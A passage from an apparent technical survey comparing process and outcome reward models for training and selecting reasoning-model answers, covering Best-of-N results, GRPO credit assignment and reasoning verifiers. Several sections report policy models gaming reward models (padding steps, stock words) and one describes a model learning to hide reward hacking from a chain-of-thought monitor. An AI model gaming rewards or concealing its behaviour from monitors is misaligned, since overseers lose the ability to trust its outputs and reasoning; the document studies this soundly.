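The reasoning outcome model did best with every policy model. Lee and colleagues call the reasoning process model "not competitive", which is a little harsh, since it trailed the scalar models by more than a point on average with two candidates but caught up with 16. Still, it takes far more compute to run than a scalar model and was no more accurate.

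The same ranking held with two other base models, each with 8 billion parameters. In tests on new datasets, the reasoning outcome model was again the best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, both reasoning models clearly beat the scalar ones, and the reasoning outcome model beat the reasoning process model with one policy model and roughly matched it with the other.

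### Answers that recover from an error

One possible cause is the usual convention for step labels, which treats every step after the first error as wrong. Policy models that write long chains of thought often correct their own mistakes. In the pen problem, such a model might write "7 × 12 = 82; no, 7 × 12 = 84; 84 + 3 = 87; 87 − 18 = 69." A process reward model might score these steps 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, so the answer gets the lowest score, 0.05. If another answer reaches 71 through a less obvious mistake that scores 0.30, Best-of-2 returns 71 instead of the correct 69.

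In ProcessBench, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step but end in the correct answer. Both process models were particularly bad at judging these solutions. With a larger base model, the outcome models judged them better and the process models judged them worse. To check whether the outcome models were relying only on memorized answers, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome models' performance dropped sharply, so they do use the steps.

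Of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions, 15.3% is about 520, and these are probably the 521 on which Zhang and colleagues tested process reward models. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for finding the error, while Lee and colleagues gave credit for accepting the answer. Accepting these solutions is right for someone who only needs the answer to a multiple-choice question, but not for someone who needs a valid derivation, at least if the error still stands. The 521 solutions can also include ones where two mistakes cancel out, so they may not all be recoveries.

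Yang, He and colleagues (*Beyond the First Error*, 2025) studied recoveries by giving three open process reward models two sets of solutions with correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the policy model had made a mistake and corrected it. The table shows how often each reward model judged the solutions correct.

| Process reward model | All steps correct | Error, later corrected |
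|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues then adopted a different labeling rule, which counts a step that builds on an earlier error as wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach as right. They had a language model label solutions this way and trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on the labels. It chose a correct answer from 64 candidates for 81.6% of the 500 MATH test problems, compared with 77.8% for the next-best process model. Among models trained on the same solutions, the one using the new labels reached 78.6% and the one using rollout labels 76.0%. They did not test an outcome reward model, so it is unclear whether a process model trained this way would beat one.

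Their model also scores each answer by its last step, which avoids penalizing an error that the policy model has already fixed. Lee and colleagues tried this too, and it did slightly worse than using the lowest step score for all five policy models. This may be because they had trained their process models only on steps up to the first error, so those models couldn't learn that a correction deserves a high score. The result could also mean that recoveries matter less than expected. Switching to the last step's score probably requires changing the training labels too.

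### Errors that add up with length

Longer answers give a process reward model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently of each other, and one flag is enough to reject an answer. A fully correct answer with $n$ steps then passes with probability $0.98^n$, which is 82% for 10 steps but only 36% for 50. To pass 82% of correct 50-step answers, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 0.4% of correct steps. In practice, wrong flags tend to cluster in the same answers, so the pass rate would fall more slowly as answers get longer.

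Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct, given that the earlier steps are, and let $\hat{u}_t$ be the reward model's estimate. The probability that the whole answer is correct is the product of the $u_t$. If the reward model multiplies its own estimates, its errors add up on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right).$$

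The theorems bound the average squared error for an answer with $T$ steps:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{scalar process:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T \\ \text{reasoning process:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)\,T \\ \text{outcome:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \le \tau_{\text{o}}^2 + \beta^2 \end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower bound on the average variance of single-step errors. Errors on nearby steps may partly cancel, but $2k\rho$ limits this cancellation because errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated and the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$. The theorems assume that $\sigma^2$ is larger than $2k\rho$. The extra $\tau^2$ comes from the randomness of a sampled analysis. For the outcome models, $\tau_{\text{o}}^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the error, and $\beta^2$ is its average squared bias.

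A process model's squared error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, and faster if the model samples a written analysis, while an outcome model's error has an upper limit that does not depend on length. For example, if $\sigma^2 - 2k\rho = 0.02$, the process model's squared error is at least 0.2 for 10 steps and 1.0 for 50, so the typical estimate is off by a factor of at least 1.6 and 2.7, respectively.

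The contrast between process and outcome models is weaker than it looks, because the theorem for outcome models assumes that the variance of their error doesn't grow with answer length, and long answers could well be harder for them too. The proofs also assume that a correct last step means all earlier steps were correct, which excludes answers that recover from a mistake. They further assume that the process model multiplies its step scores, although the experiments use the minimum. Finally, a large error does no harm in Best-of-N if it affects all candidates equally, since only their ranking matters.

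The experiments support the length effect for one of the two process models. Across the 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and a reward model's gain over a majority vote was −0.608 for the reasoning process model, −0.058 for the scalar process model, 0.316 for the scalar outcome model and 0.399 for the reasoning outcome model. With 14 data points, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, so only the reasoning process model's is significant. On individual answers, though, both process models got worse faster than the outcome models did as length increased.

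### Noisy labels and missing long answers

To test the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's step labels at random. The scalar process model got much worse, but the reasoning process model still performed well. Noisy labels could therefore explain why the scalar process model lost its lead on MMLU-Pro, where a language model had labeled the steps. When the team replaced about 60% of those labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scalar process model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, about a point above the scalar outcome model but still well below the reasoning outcome model's 70.0%.

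For the reasoning process model, Lee and colleagues blame the filtering of its training data. To be kept, an example analysis for this model had to match every step label up to the first error, whereas one for the reasoning outcome model only had to match the final label. If the model writing the analyses matched each step label 95% of the time, independently, it would match all of them for 77% of five-step answers but only 36% of twenty-step answers. The filter therefore removes long answers more often than short ones. Overall, it kept 28.0% of answers for the reasoning process model and 51.1% for the reasoning outcome model. In engineering, it kept 13.5% and 37.0%.

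The team measured the resulting mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which the lengths in one set would have to change to match those in another. The distance between training and test answers was 3.08 for the reasoning process model and 0.53 for the reasoning outcome model. In mathematics, the reasoning process model had the smaller distance (1.60 against 2.43). Its gain over a majority vote tended to be smaller in subjects where the distance was larger (a correlation of −0.625 across the 14 subjects).

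This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The filter also removes the most answers from subjects with long answers, so the correlations with distance and with length may reflect the same effect. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the answers and cut the distance to 2.00, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The filter also left the reasoning process model with about half as many training examples as the reasoning outcome model (94,156 against 171,780), which may have hurt its performance however long those examples were.

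### Cost and guidance

The reasoning outcome model is accurate but slow. Scoring one answer took 0.0005 seconds with either scalar model, 0.0571 seconds with the reasoning outcome model, and 0.0306 seconds with the reasoning process model, which is faster because it stops at the first error. Scoring 16 candidates therefore takes less than 0.01 seconds with a scalar model and about 0.9 seconds with the reasoning outcome model.

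However, the reasoning models need less training data. When the team trained a separate reward model for each subject, the scalar models lost a lot of accuracy, while the reasoning models lost little. Based on these findings, Lee and colleagues give the following advice.

| Situation | Recommended reward model |
|---|---|
| Short answers, clean step labels, little time per answer | Scalar process |
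| Long answers or frequent recoveries | Reasoning outcome, or scalar outcome if computation is limited |
| Mixed or changing subjects | Reasoning outcome |
| Noisy labels | Either outcome model |
| Strict limits on computation or time | Either scalar model |
| Little training data | Either reasoning model |

The first row depends on the time limit, because the reasoning models were more accurate than the scalar process model even with short mathematics answers and human labels.

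The advice also comes from a narrow set of training methods. All four models learned by supervised fine-tuning of small adapters (a limited number of added weights) rather than the whole network. Lee and colleagues expect full fine-tuning to give the same pattern, but did not test it. The models also judged only text and could not use tools such as a calculator.

The restriction to supervised fine-tuning matters most for the reasoning process model, because reinforcement learning does not need example analyses and so avoids the filter. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an analysis, a label for each step and a label for the whole answer, and rewarded it only for getting the whole-answer label right. With 3,200 training answers and no step labels, the model's ProcessBench score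 rose from 60.3 to 85.2. ProcessBench tests finding errors, not choosing answers, but the result suggests that the reasoning process model's weakness on MMLU-Pro may come from how Lee and colleagues trained it rather than from scoring steps.

### Other direct comparisons

Other studies of mathematics mostly agree with the first half of Lee and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues collected published comparisons of process and outcome models, and the process model did better in all of them, usually by two to six points. With 256 candidates on MATH problems, the Math-Shepherd process model beat the outcome model by 4.1, 2.3 and 1.7 points with three different policy models. Some of these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward model, because they pair the process model with a search over partial answers and the outcome model with plain Best-of-N.

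In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared existing scalar process and outcome models that differ in both base model and training data. The process model scored higher in five of six Best-of-N comparisons and four points lower in the other. Both kinds did worse than a majority vote on easy questions and better on hard ones. Few other samples usually reached the wrong answers with the highest scores, so a majority vote would have rejected them. Li and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer.

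Training a process reward model on both step and outcome labels can also help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), adding outcome labels raised Best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems, averaged over six policy models, from 72.1% to 73.4%. The paper's own method of combining the labels reached 74.4%.

The rule for combining step scores seems to matter little for accuracy in mathematics, even when it changes which solution is chosen. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps. With one of Qwen's process reward models, the two rules chose different solutions for 216 of 500 MATH problems, but the product chose correct solutions for 372 problems and the geometric mean for 369. The product was less stable. When Zheng replaced one of the 32 candidates with a copy of another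 solution that had one step deleted, the choice changed more often under the product in all 14 combinations of reward model and dataset, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

There is much less evidence outside mathematics, and the main result in favor of step scores comes from AI agents that call tools. *ToolComp* (2025) compares scalar process and outcome models with the same 8-billion-parameter base. When choosing among 30 attempts at each task, the best process model picked a correct one 42.7% of the time and the outcome model 23.9%. The process model's accuracy depended heavily on how its step scores were combined. With attempts from a fine-tuned policy model, scoring each attempt by its highest step score gave 60.3% accuracy, while the mean gave 25.7%, the minimum 23.7% and the product 23.1%.

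Taking the highest score lets one good step make up for any number of bad ones. This works because the highest-scoring step usually comes late in the attempt, when the agent has already recovered from its mistakes. The minimum and the mean still penalize those mistakes, which is the same problem that Lee and colleagues found. The process model's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the comparison uses the version and combining rule that did best on the test tasks. The model also received the results each tool returned, information that a process model for law or history questions lacks. Removing those results lowered its accuracy from 60.3% to 55.4%.

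## Step scores as a reward for training

Choosing among finished answers only requires knowing which one is best, but training can also use information about where an answer went wrong. In the pen problem, suppose the policy model writes 7 × 12 = 84; 84 + 3 = 87; 87 − 18 = 71. A checker gives this answer 0. If other answers in the group are correct, GRPO assigns every token of the wrong one the same negative advantage, which makes the two correct steps less likely along with the faulty subtraction. A step reward could penalize only the subtraction. This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame for the result. It gets harder as answers get longer, because a single pass or fail gives very little information about any one of 150 steps.

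Step scores could also help when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from. If the policy model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ sampled answers fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, which is 66% for $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts from MATH before GRPO training, and on 39.9% after one pass. On a harder set, DAPO-MATH, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%. A reward model that scored nearly correct solutions above hopeless ones would give the policy model a training signal on these prompts.

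### Why the advantage shrinks

A reward model can be good at choosing answers and still work poorly for training, because each update makes the answers it overrates more common. Suppose it overrates answers with a certain flaw, and 1% of answers have it. In Best-of-8, there is an 8% chance that at least one candidate has the flaw. But if each training update multiplies the odds of the flaw by 1.1, its share grows from 1% to 54% after 50 updates and to more than 99% after 100.

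Step scores also tend to be least reliable on hard problems, where they matter most for training. Agrawal and colleagues multiplied the step scores in each solution and compared the products with the correctness of the final answers. The products matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems, less well on olympiad problems, and worst on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores.

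The way developers turn step scores into a reward can create further loopholes. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, three good steps scored 0.9 each earn 2.7, and adding four steps that restate the same facts, also scored 0.9 each, raises the total to 6.3. Liu and colleagues cite several reports of policy models that learned to insert correct but unnecessary steps. Others learned to write extremely few steps, which also raised the reward without improving accuracy.

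Some partial fixes limit how much reward a model can gain by adding extra steps. One caps the total reward from high step scores. Another rewards the change in score from each step to the next. These changes add up to the last score minus the first, so extra steps in between earn nothing. A method called PURE concentrates the reward on the lowest-scoring step, so adding steps cannot raise it. None of these fixes helps if the reward model gives a high score to a wrong step.

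### What happened in training runs

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. Finally, a trained process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. The paper still described such models as good at reranking answers and guiding a search, but found their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small for the extra computation.

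DeepSeek published no figures for this comparison and cautioned that its failure did not show the approach could not work. The difficulties of defining and judging steps are specific to process reward models, but reward hacking also affects outcome reward models. When DeepSeek trained a policy model against its own helpfulness model, which scores whole responses, the reward kept rising while the policy model got worse at competition programming.

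In their survey, Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that process reward models have a fairly clear advantage in selection, but that outcome rewards can do better in online reinforcement learning. They describe the PAPO project, which trained a policy model on mathematics with GRPO. When step scores were the only reward, the policy model learned to exploit them and training collapsed. Multiplying the step-based reward by the outcome reward gave only small and inconsistent gains over the outcome reward alone. PAPO's own method therefore uses outcomes to separate right answers from wrong ones, and step scores only to compare right answers with each other.

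There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from step scores. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as step labels if the training data cover enough of the possible partial solutions. For hard problems with long answers, the data may well not cover enough of them.

Other results in the survey favor step scores. One team trained a process reward model on easy mathematics problems, then used its scores as the reward for training a policy model on harder ones. The policy model reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier reinforcement learning result and 31.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset. Another study found that adding step scores to checker rewards raised accuracy in mathematics. The survey does not settle whether step scores have a basic weakness as a training reward or whether developers have mostly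 used them badly.

### Mixing step and outcome rewards

One way to separate these explanations is to use step rewards that are hard to fool. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, came close to this in a study from July 2026. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO and five mixtures of two rewards:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

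$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{process}}$ is the share of steps whose calculations match the reference solution, with a penalty for answers more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. A program does the matching, so no trained reward model is involved.

| Weight on steps, λ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
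| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |

Accuracy rose with the weight on steps, except that a weight of 0.1 did worse than a weight of zero. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflict at that setting, but each row comes from a single training run, so the dip could be chance. The ten-point gap between rewarding only steps and rewarding only the outcome is more convincing, but it also needs to be confirmed with more runs.

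The reasoning did not improve in the same way. On 45 test questions, the model trained only on steps wrote logically well-formed reasoning 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the model trained only on outcomes. Its solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions, by an average of 6.5 steps compared with 3.6. The paper's abstract claims the opposite on both points. The model trained on the mixture with a weight of 0.9 did best of the trained models, with well-formed reasoning 60% of the time and an average difference of 3.5 steps. Each matching step earned credit, so training only on steps gave the model an incentive to write more of them, even with the length penalty.

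The step reward in this experiment gives partial credit. An answer with two correct steps out of three and a wrong result earns 0.67 instead of 0, so a group of wrong answers can still contain useful differences in reward. The experiment does not test credit assignment in the strict sense, because $R_{\text{process}}$ is a single number for the whole answer and GRPO still gives every token in it the same advantage. The result suggests that partial credit helps a small model when the step scores are accurate, which fits the view that errors in trained reward models cause much of the trouble in other projects. But the method needs a reference solution for every problem, and a valid solution that takes a different route may earn less credit.

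### Step scores under a checker's control

*VeriGate*, from May 2026, uses step scores from a trained process reward model only when a checker finds that none of the sampled answers to a prompt match the reference answer. If some are right and some are wrong, training proceeds exactly as in GRPO. If all are right, the method does nothing extra. PAPO instead uses step scores among correct answers, but both designs prevent a step score from ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

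When the step scores do take over, each step gets its own advantage. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in answer $i$, which has $n_i$ steps, the credit for step $j$ is the sum of the scores from that step to the end:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{n_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}.$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all answers in the group. The sum credits an early step for the good steps that follow it.

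Take a group of two wrong answers to the pen problem. Answer A goes wrong only in the last subtraction, and its steps score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08. Answer B starts by adding 7 and 12 and never corrects that mistake, and its three steps score 0.10 each.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: credit | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| A: advantage | +1.98 | +0.59 | −0.77 |
| B: credit | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
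| B: advantage | −0.46 | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Plain GRPO would provide no training signal from this group, but with step scores, the update reinforces A's two correct steps and discourages A's last step and all of B.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages do not change if every $c_{i,j}$ for a prompt rises by the same amount or grows by the same factor, so a policy model gains nothing from a habit that raises them all equally. GRPO already has this property for whole-answer rewards. But a habit that adds 0.1 to every step score does not raise every $c_{i,j}$ equally. In a six-step answer, it adds 0.6 to the first step's credit and 0.1 to the last step's. For the same reason, the formula still has some bias towards length. Six mediocre steps at 0.5 give the first step more credit (3.0) than three good steps at 0.9 (2.7).

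The experiments trained Qwen models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy across the six for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only if all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Credit for each step, always | 21.7% |
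| Credit for each step, only if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Limiting when step scores count made the biggest difference, raising accuracy by 16.7 points for the product and 6.1 points for separate credit. With the limit in place, giving each step separate credit was only 1.1 points more accurate than using the product. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having any signal on hard prompts, and little from knowing which step to change.

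The paper reports relative gains over GRPO that average about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, but average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the smaller model's gain comes from one set of competition problems, AMC, where accuracy went from 15.1% to 27.7%. A variant of GRPO that corrects a bias in the update and needs no reward model averaged 26.6%.

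The evidence on reward hacking is clearer. When the product of step scores was the only reward, the scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. The wrong answers with high scores were longer than other wrong answers and overused certain stock words. Agrawal and colleagues also rescored the outputs with Math-Shepherd's reward model, which was not used in training. The policy model trained on products scored 0.51 with the reward model used in its training and 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's. The one trained with VeriGate scored 0.20 and 0.14. But only about 1.7% and 1.6% of their answers were correct, so VeriGate's higher score with Math-Shepherd's model did not come with more correct answers.

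In another experiment, step scores without any checker did better than the checker alone. The team trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH prompts that it had failed every time after one pass of GRPO. Average accuracy was 14.9% with the checker alone, 23.4% with the product of step scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. Even an exploitable reward can help on prompts where the checker gives almost no reward because it almost never finds a correct answer.

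Adding the checker's verdict to the step scores on every prompt, at various weights, gave no consistent improvement. Palandye and colleagues got a different result with the mixtures they tested, possibly because their step rewards came from reference solutions.

### The step reward inside GRPO

The case for step scores assumes that outcome rewards say nothing about individual steps. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this is not quite true. Sampled answers to the same prompt often start with the same tokens. On those shared tokens, GRPO adds up the advantages of all the answers that contain them. If $K$ is the set of answers that share a step, $|K|$ is their number and $\bar r_K$ is their average reward, then

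$$\sum_{i \in K} A_i = |K| \cdot \frac{\bar r_K - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The shared step is therefore treated as if it had its own reward, $\bar r_K$, the average outcome of several completions from the same point. Monte Carlo labeling estimates a soft step label in the same way.

Suppose three of four answers to the pen problem begin with "7 × 12 = 84" and the fourth begins with "7 × 12 = 82". Two of the three reach the correct result, 69, while the third and the fourth are wrong. The four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. They add up to +1 on the step "7 × 12 = 84", so this step becomes more probable even though it also appears in a wrong answer. The step "7 × 12 = 82" gets −1. GRPO therefore credits the first step correctly without any step scores.

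The proof requires that training average the loss over all tokens in the group, as common software does, and make only one update per batch. To see how often answers share a beginning, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With six answers per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had shared beginnings that created extra steps. With 36 answers per group, all 1,100 groups had them.

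These figures overstate how much credit assignment takes place. A group counts even if two answers share just one token that the others lack, and sharing ends at the first different token. Two answers that do the same calculation in different words get no shared credit for it. In a long answer, every token after the last shared one gets only the outcome reward, although the shared portion grew during training.

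The equivalence also adds no new information, since it describes an update that GRPO was already making. If all answers in a group fail, every shared step has an average reward of zero and the update is still zero. A trained process reward model can still provide a signal in that case because it has learned from other problems. The proof does weaken Agrawal and colleagues' claim that GRPO cannot treat steps differently.

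It also exposes a possible defect in GRPO. Suppose three answers share a beginning and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three in the group earn 0.5 each. The answers that share the beginning average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes that beginning less probable, although it leads to the best answer. The factor $|K|$ triples the effect. Sullivan and Koller propose dividing each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. Models trained with this change beat those trained with standard GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. For a small Llama model, it rose in one setting and fell slightly in the other.

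### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

Lightman and colleagues argued in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that rewarding steps, or process supervision, also has a safety advantage. An outcome reward accepts any reasoning that produces the desired result, including reasoning that exploits a flaw in the checker. Process supervision rewards the policy model for reasoning that people endorse, which should also be easier for people to follow. Because it gave better results in their tests, they hoped developers could gain this safety without giving up performance.

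Some support for this comes from using reward models to choose among answers. According to Liu and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues' process reward model reduced reasoning errors in the chosen solutions from 4.4% to 3.5%, while the final answers were about equally accurate. Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward models only by choosing among answers, so they did not observe how a policy model changes when it is trained to produce reasoning that the reward model scores highly.

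The argument depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what determines the policy model's behavior. If it doesn't, training can change the reasoning without changing the behavior. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and coauthors, who used a second model to look for flaws in a policy model's reasoning and included its assessment in the training reward. The policy model could learn to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping it.

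As in this experiment, a reward for correct steps depends on the text of the reasoning, so the policy model can earn more by changing the text alone. It might guess an answer and then write a plausible derivation, which a process reward model would score like a real one. If the reward is the lowest step score, the policy model can also raise it by deleting a doubtful step. Under the usual labeling convention, everything after the first error counts as wrong, so the policy model is penalized even when it corrects itself, as in "7 × 12 = 82; no, 84". The easiest way to avoid that penalty may be to stop admitting mistakes, although none of the training studies above tested for that.

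The main difference is that a monitor reading the reasoning can only penalize reward hacking that shows in the text, while a correctness score applies to a claim that can be checked. The policy model can avoid the monitor's penalty by not mentioning the hacking. But rewording 87 − 18 = 71 doesn't make it true, and if the problem requires the subtraction, the most direct way to a high score is to do it correctly. The risk is therefore smaller for short mathematical solutions with accurate step scores. It is greater when the scores measure whether reasoning looks acceptable, or when the text is a long chain of thought that developers also want to monitor for misbehavior.

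Developers also have to choose which text the reward model scores. Many reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate, shorter solution for the user. Developers can score only the steps of the solution, so that the reward puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought, which they monitor. The chain of thought then gets no step-level credit, although it is usually the longest part of the output and the part where credit is hardest to assign.

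## Reward models that reason before they score

A scalar reward model has to detect a mistake such as 87 − 18 = 71 in a single pass through the network, while a reasoning reward model can work out the subtraction in writing before it scores the answer.

### Three meanings of "generative"

Papers call reward models "generative" whether they write out their reasoning or output only a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds in *Generative Verifiers*. One answers "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" with a single token, and the other writes an analysis of the solution before answering the same question. Other models, more common for open-ended tasks, write a list of criteria, or rubric, and judge the answer against it.

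| What the model writes | Example for the pen answer | Reasoning reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict token | "No" | no |
| Analysis, then verdict | "87 − 18 is 69, not 71. No" | yes |
| Criteria, then judgments | "Is every calculation right? Does the answer count the loose pens? …" | yes |

The results in *Generative Verifiers* support distinguishing reward models by whether they write out their reasoning before scoring. The one-token model did about as well as, or slightly better than, an ordinary classifier with a numerical output. The model that wrote analyses did substantially better than the one-token model.

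*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) also describes a generative reward model, but trains it without written rationales and uses the model's confidence in its verdict as the reward, so the model counts as scalar here. CLoud, which Liu and colleagues describe, counts as a reasoning reward model because it writes a critique first and its score depends on that critique, although it produces the score through a separate output layer, as a classifier would.

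### From a written verdict to a number

A bare "Yes" or "No" is of limited use for Best-of-N, because ten of sixteen candidates may all get a "Yes". Developers therefore use the probability that the model assigns to the verdict token, and average it over several sampled analyses. With $K$ analyses, and $p_k$ for the probabilities at the verdict position after analysis $k$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k(\text{Yes})}{p_k(\text{Yes}) + p_k(\text{No})}.$$

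Lee and colleagues used this form in their four-way comparison. *Generative Verifiers* averages $p_k(\text{Yes})$ alone, which gives nearly the same result if the model puts little probability on other words. Suppose a reward model writes four analyses of the wrong pen answer, and one of them overlooks the mistake.

| Analysis | P(Yes) | P(No) | Yes / (Yes + No) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: finds the error | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
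| 2: finds the error | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3: overlooks it | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 4: finds the error | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Average | | | 0.25 |

A single analysis would have had a one-in-four chance of giving this answer a score of 0.94. The individual scores are all close to 0 or 1, as is typical. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists this clustering as a weakness of the method. Once the model has written that 87 − 18 is not 71, the word "No" is almost certain to follow, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the analysis is right. Most of the useful information about uncertainty comes from disagreement between analyses, so the model has to write several.

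Averaging helps only with mistakes that vary from sample to sample. If each analysis is independently right 70% of the time, a majority vote of nine is right about 90% of the time. But nine analyses are no better than one if the model makes the same mistake about the problem in all of them.

An example from *Generative Verifiers* shows the method working well. A solution to a word problem about streaming subscriptions overlooked the word "each". The scalar verifier gave it a score of 0.999, while the scores from the written analyses averaged 0.0015. The written analyses were much less decisive about a solution to a harder problem that contained an algebra mistake. Their average score was 0.438, compared with 0.827 from the scalar verifier.

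### Training on synthetic analyses

Supervised training needs example analyses, which people rarely write. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write analyses of solutions to GSM8K problems. They kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the solutions' known labels, then fine-tuned smaller Gemma models to imitate both the analyses and the verdicts.

This filter is weak because a guess is right half the time. If the writer judges 40% of the solutions soundly and guesses on the rest, 70% of its analyses pass, and 43% of those are lucky guesses. The team therefore showed the writer a reference solution with the correct final answer. The verifier never saw the reference, so it had to learn to write such analyses without it. The verifier improved significantly when the writer had a reference, and also when it was trained on several analyses of each solution.

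The gains over a scalar verifier are smaller than those in the paper's abstract. On abstract algebra questions, accuracy rose from 37.9% for single solutions with no verifier to 53.5%, but the scalar verifier reached 50.0%. Across four sets of mathematics questions, the lead over the scalar verifier was 0.5 to 3.5 points, and was larger in the harder subjects.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also report that on MATH problems their reasoning verifier matched the scalar verifier's Best-of-32 accuracy with only five candidates, 6.4 times fewer. But by default the reasoning verifier writes 32 analyses per candidate, so five candidates need 160 analyses, while the scalar verifier needs only 32 quick scores. The reasoning verifier therefore saves compute only if generating a candidate takes much more compute than writing an analysis.

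### ThinkPRM: a thousand filtered analyses

The verifiers in *Generative Verifiers* judged whole answers. Khalifa and colleagues used the same approach to judge individual steps, starting from models that already wrote long chains of thought.

Without further training, reasoning models were unreliable judges. Changing a few words of the instruction could move the ProcessBench score by three or four points. In some outputs, the model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and in others it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Correct judgments were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many incorrect ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

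To train the ThinkPRM models, the team had another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write analyses of solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 analyses that gave a clear verdict on every step, agreed with every human step label, and stayed under a length limit. This used about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.5 hours on one GPU. The trained models usually wrote between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens per solution.

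The smallest model's ProcessBench score rose by more than 70 points, a jump so large that it probably came more from giving usable verdicts than from getting better at mathematics. The comparison with a scalar process reward model, which the team trained from the same base on all 712,000 step labels, is more informative. ThinkPRM beat that model by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. When choosing answers outside mathematics, ThinkPRM led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 points on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the 8-point lead there amounts to about seven questions.

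Requiring agreement on every step makes lucky guesses much rarer. Coin flips for five steps would match all the labels only one time in 32. Khalifa and colleagues tested a looser filter that checked only the final verdict. It kept 128,000 analyses instead of 65,000, but the resulting model was clearly worse at guiding a search over partial solutions. Lee and colleagues objected that strict filtering removed too many long answers from their data, but a looser filter that keeps those answers also lets in more bad reasoning.

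Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM labeled a step incorrect, it was more likely to label later steps incorrect too. This could make its scores especially harsh for answers that recover from an error.

### GenPRM: checking steps with code

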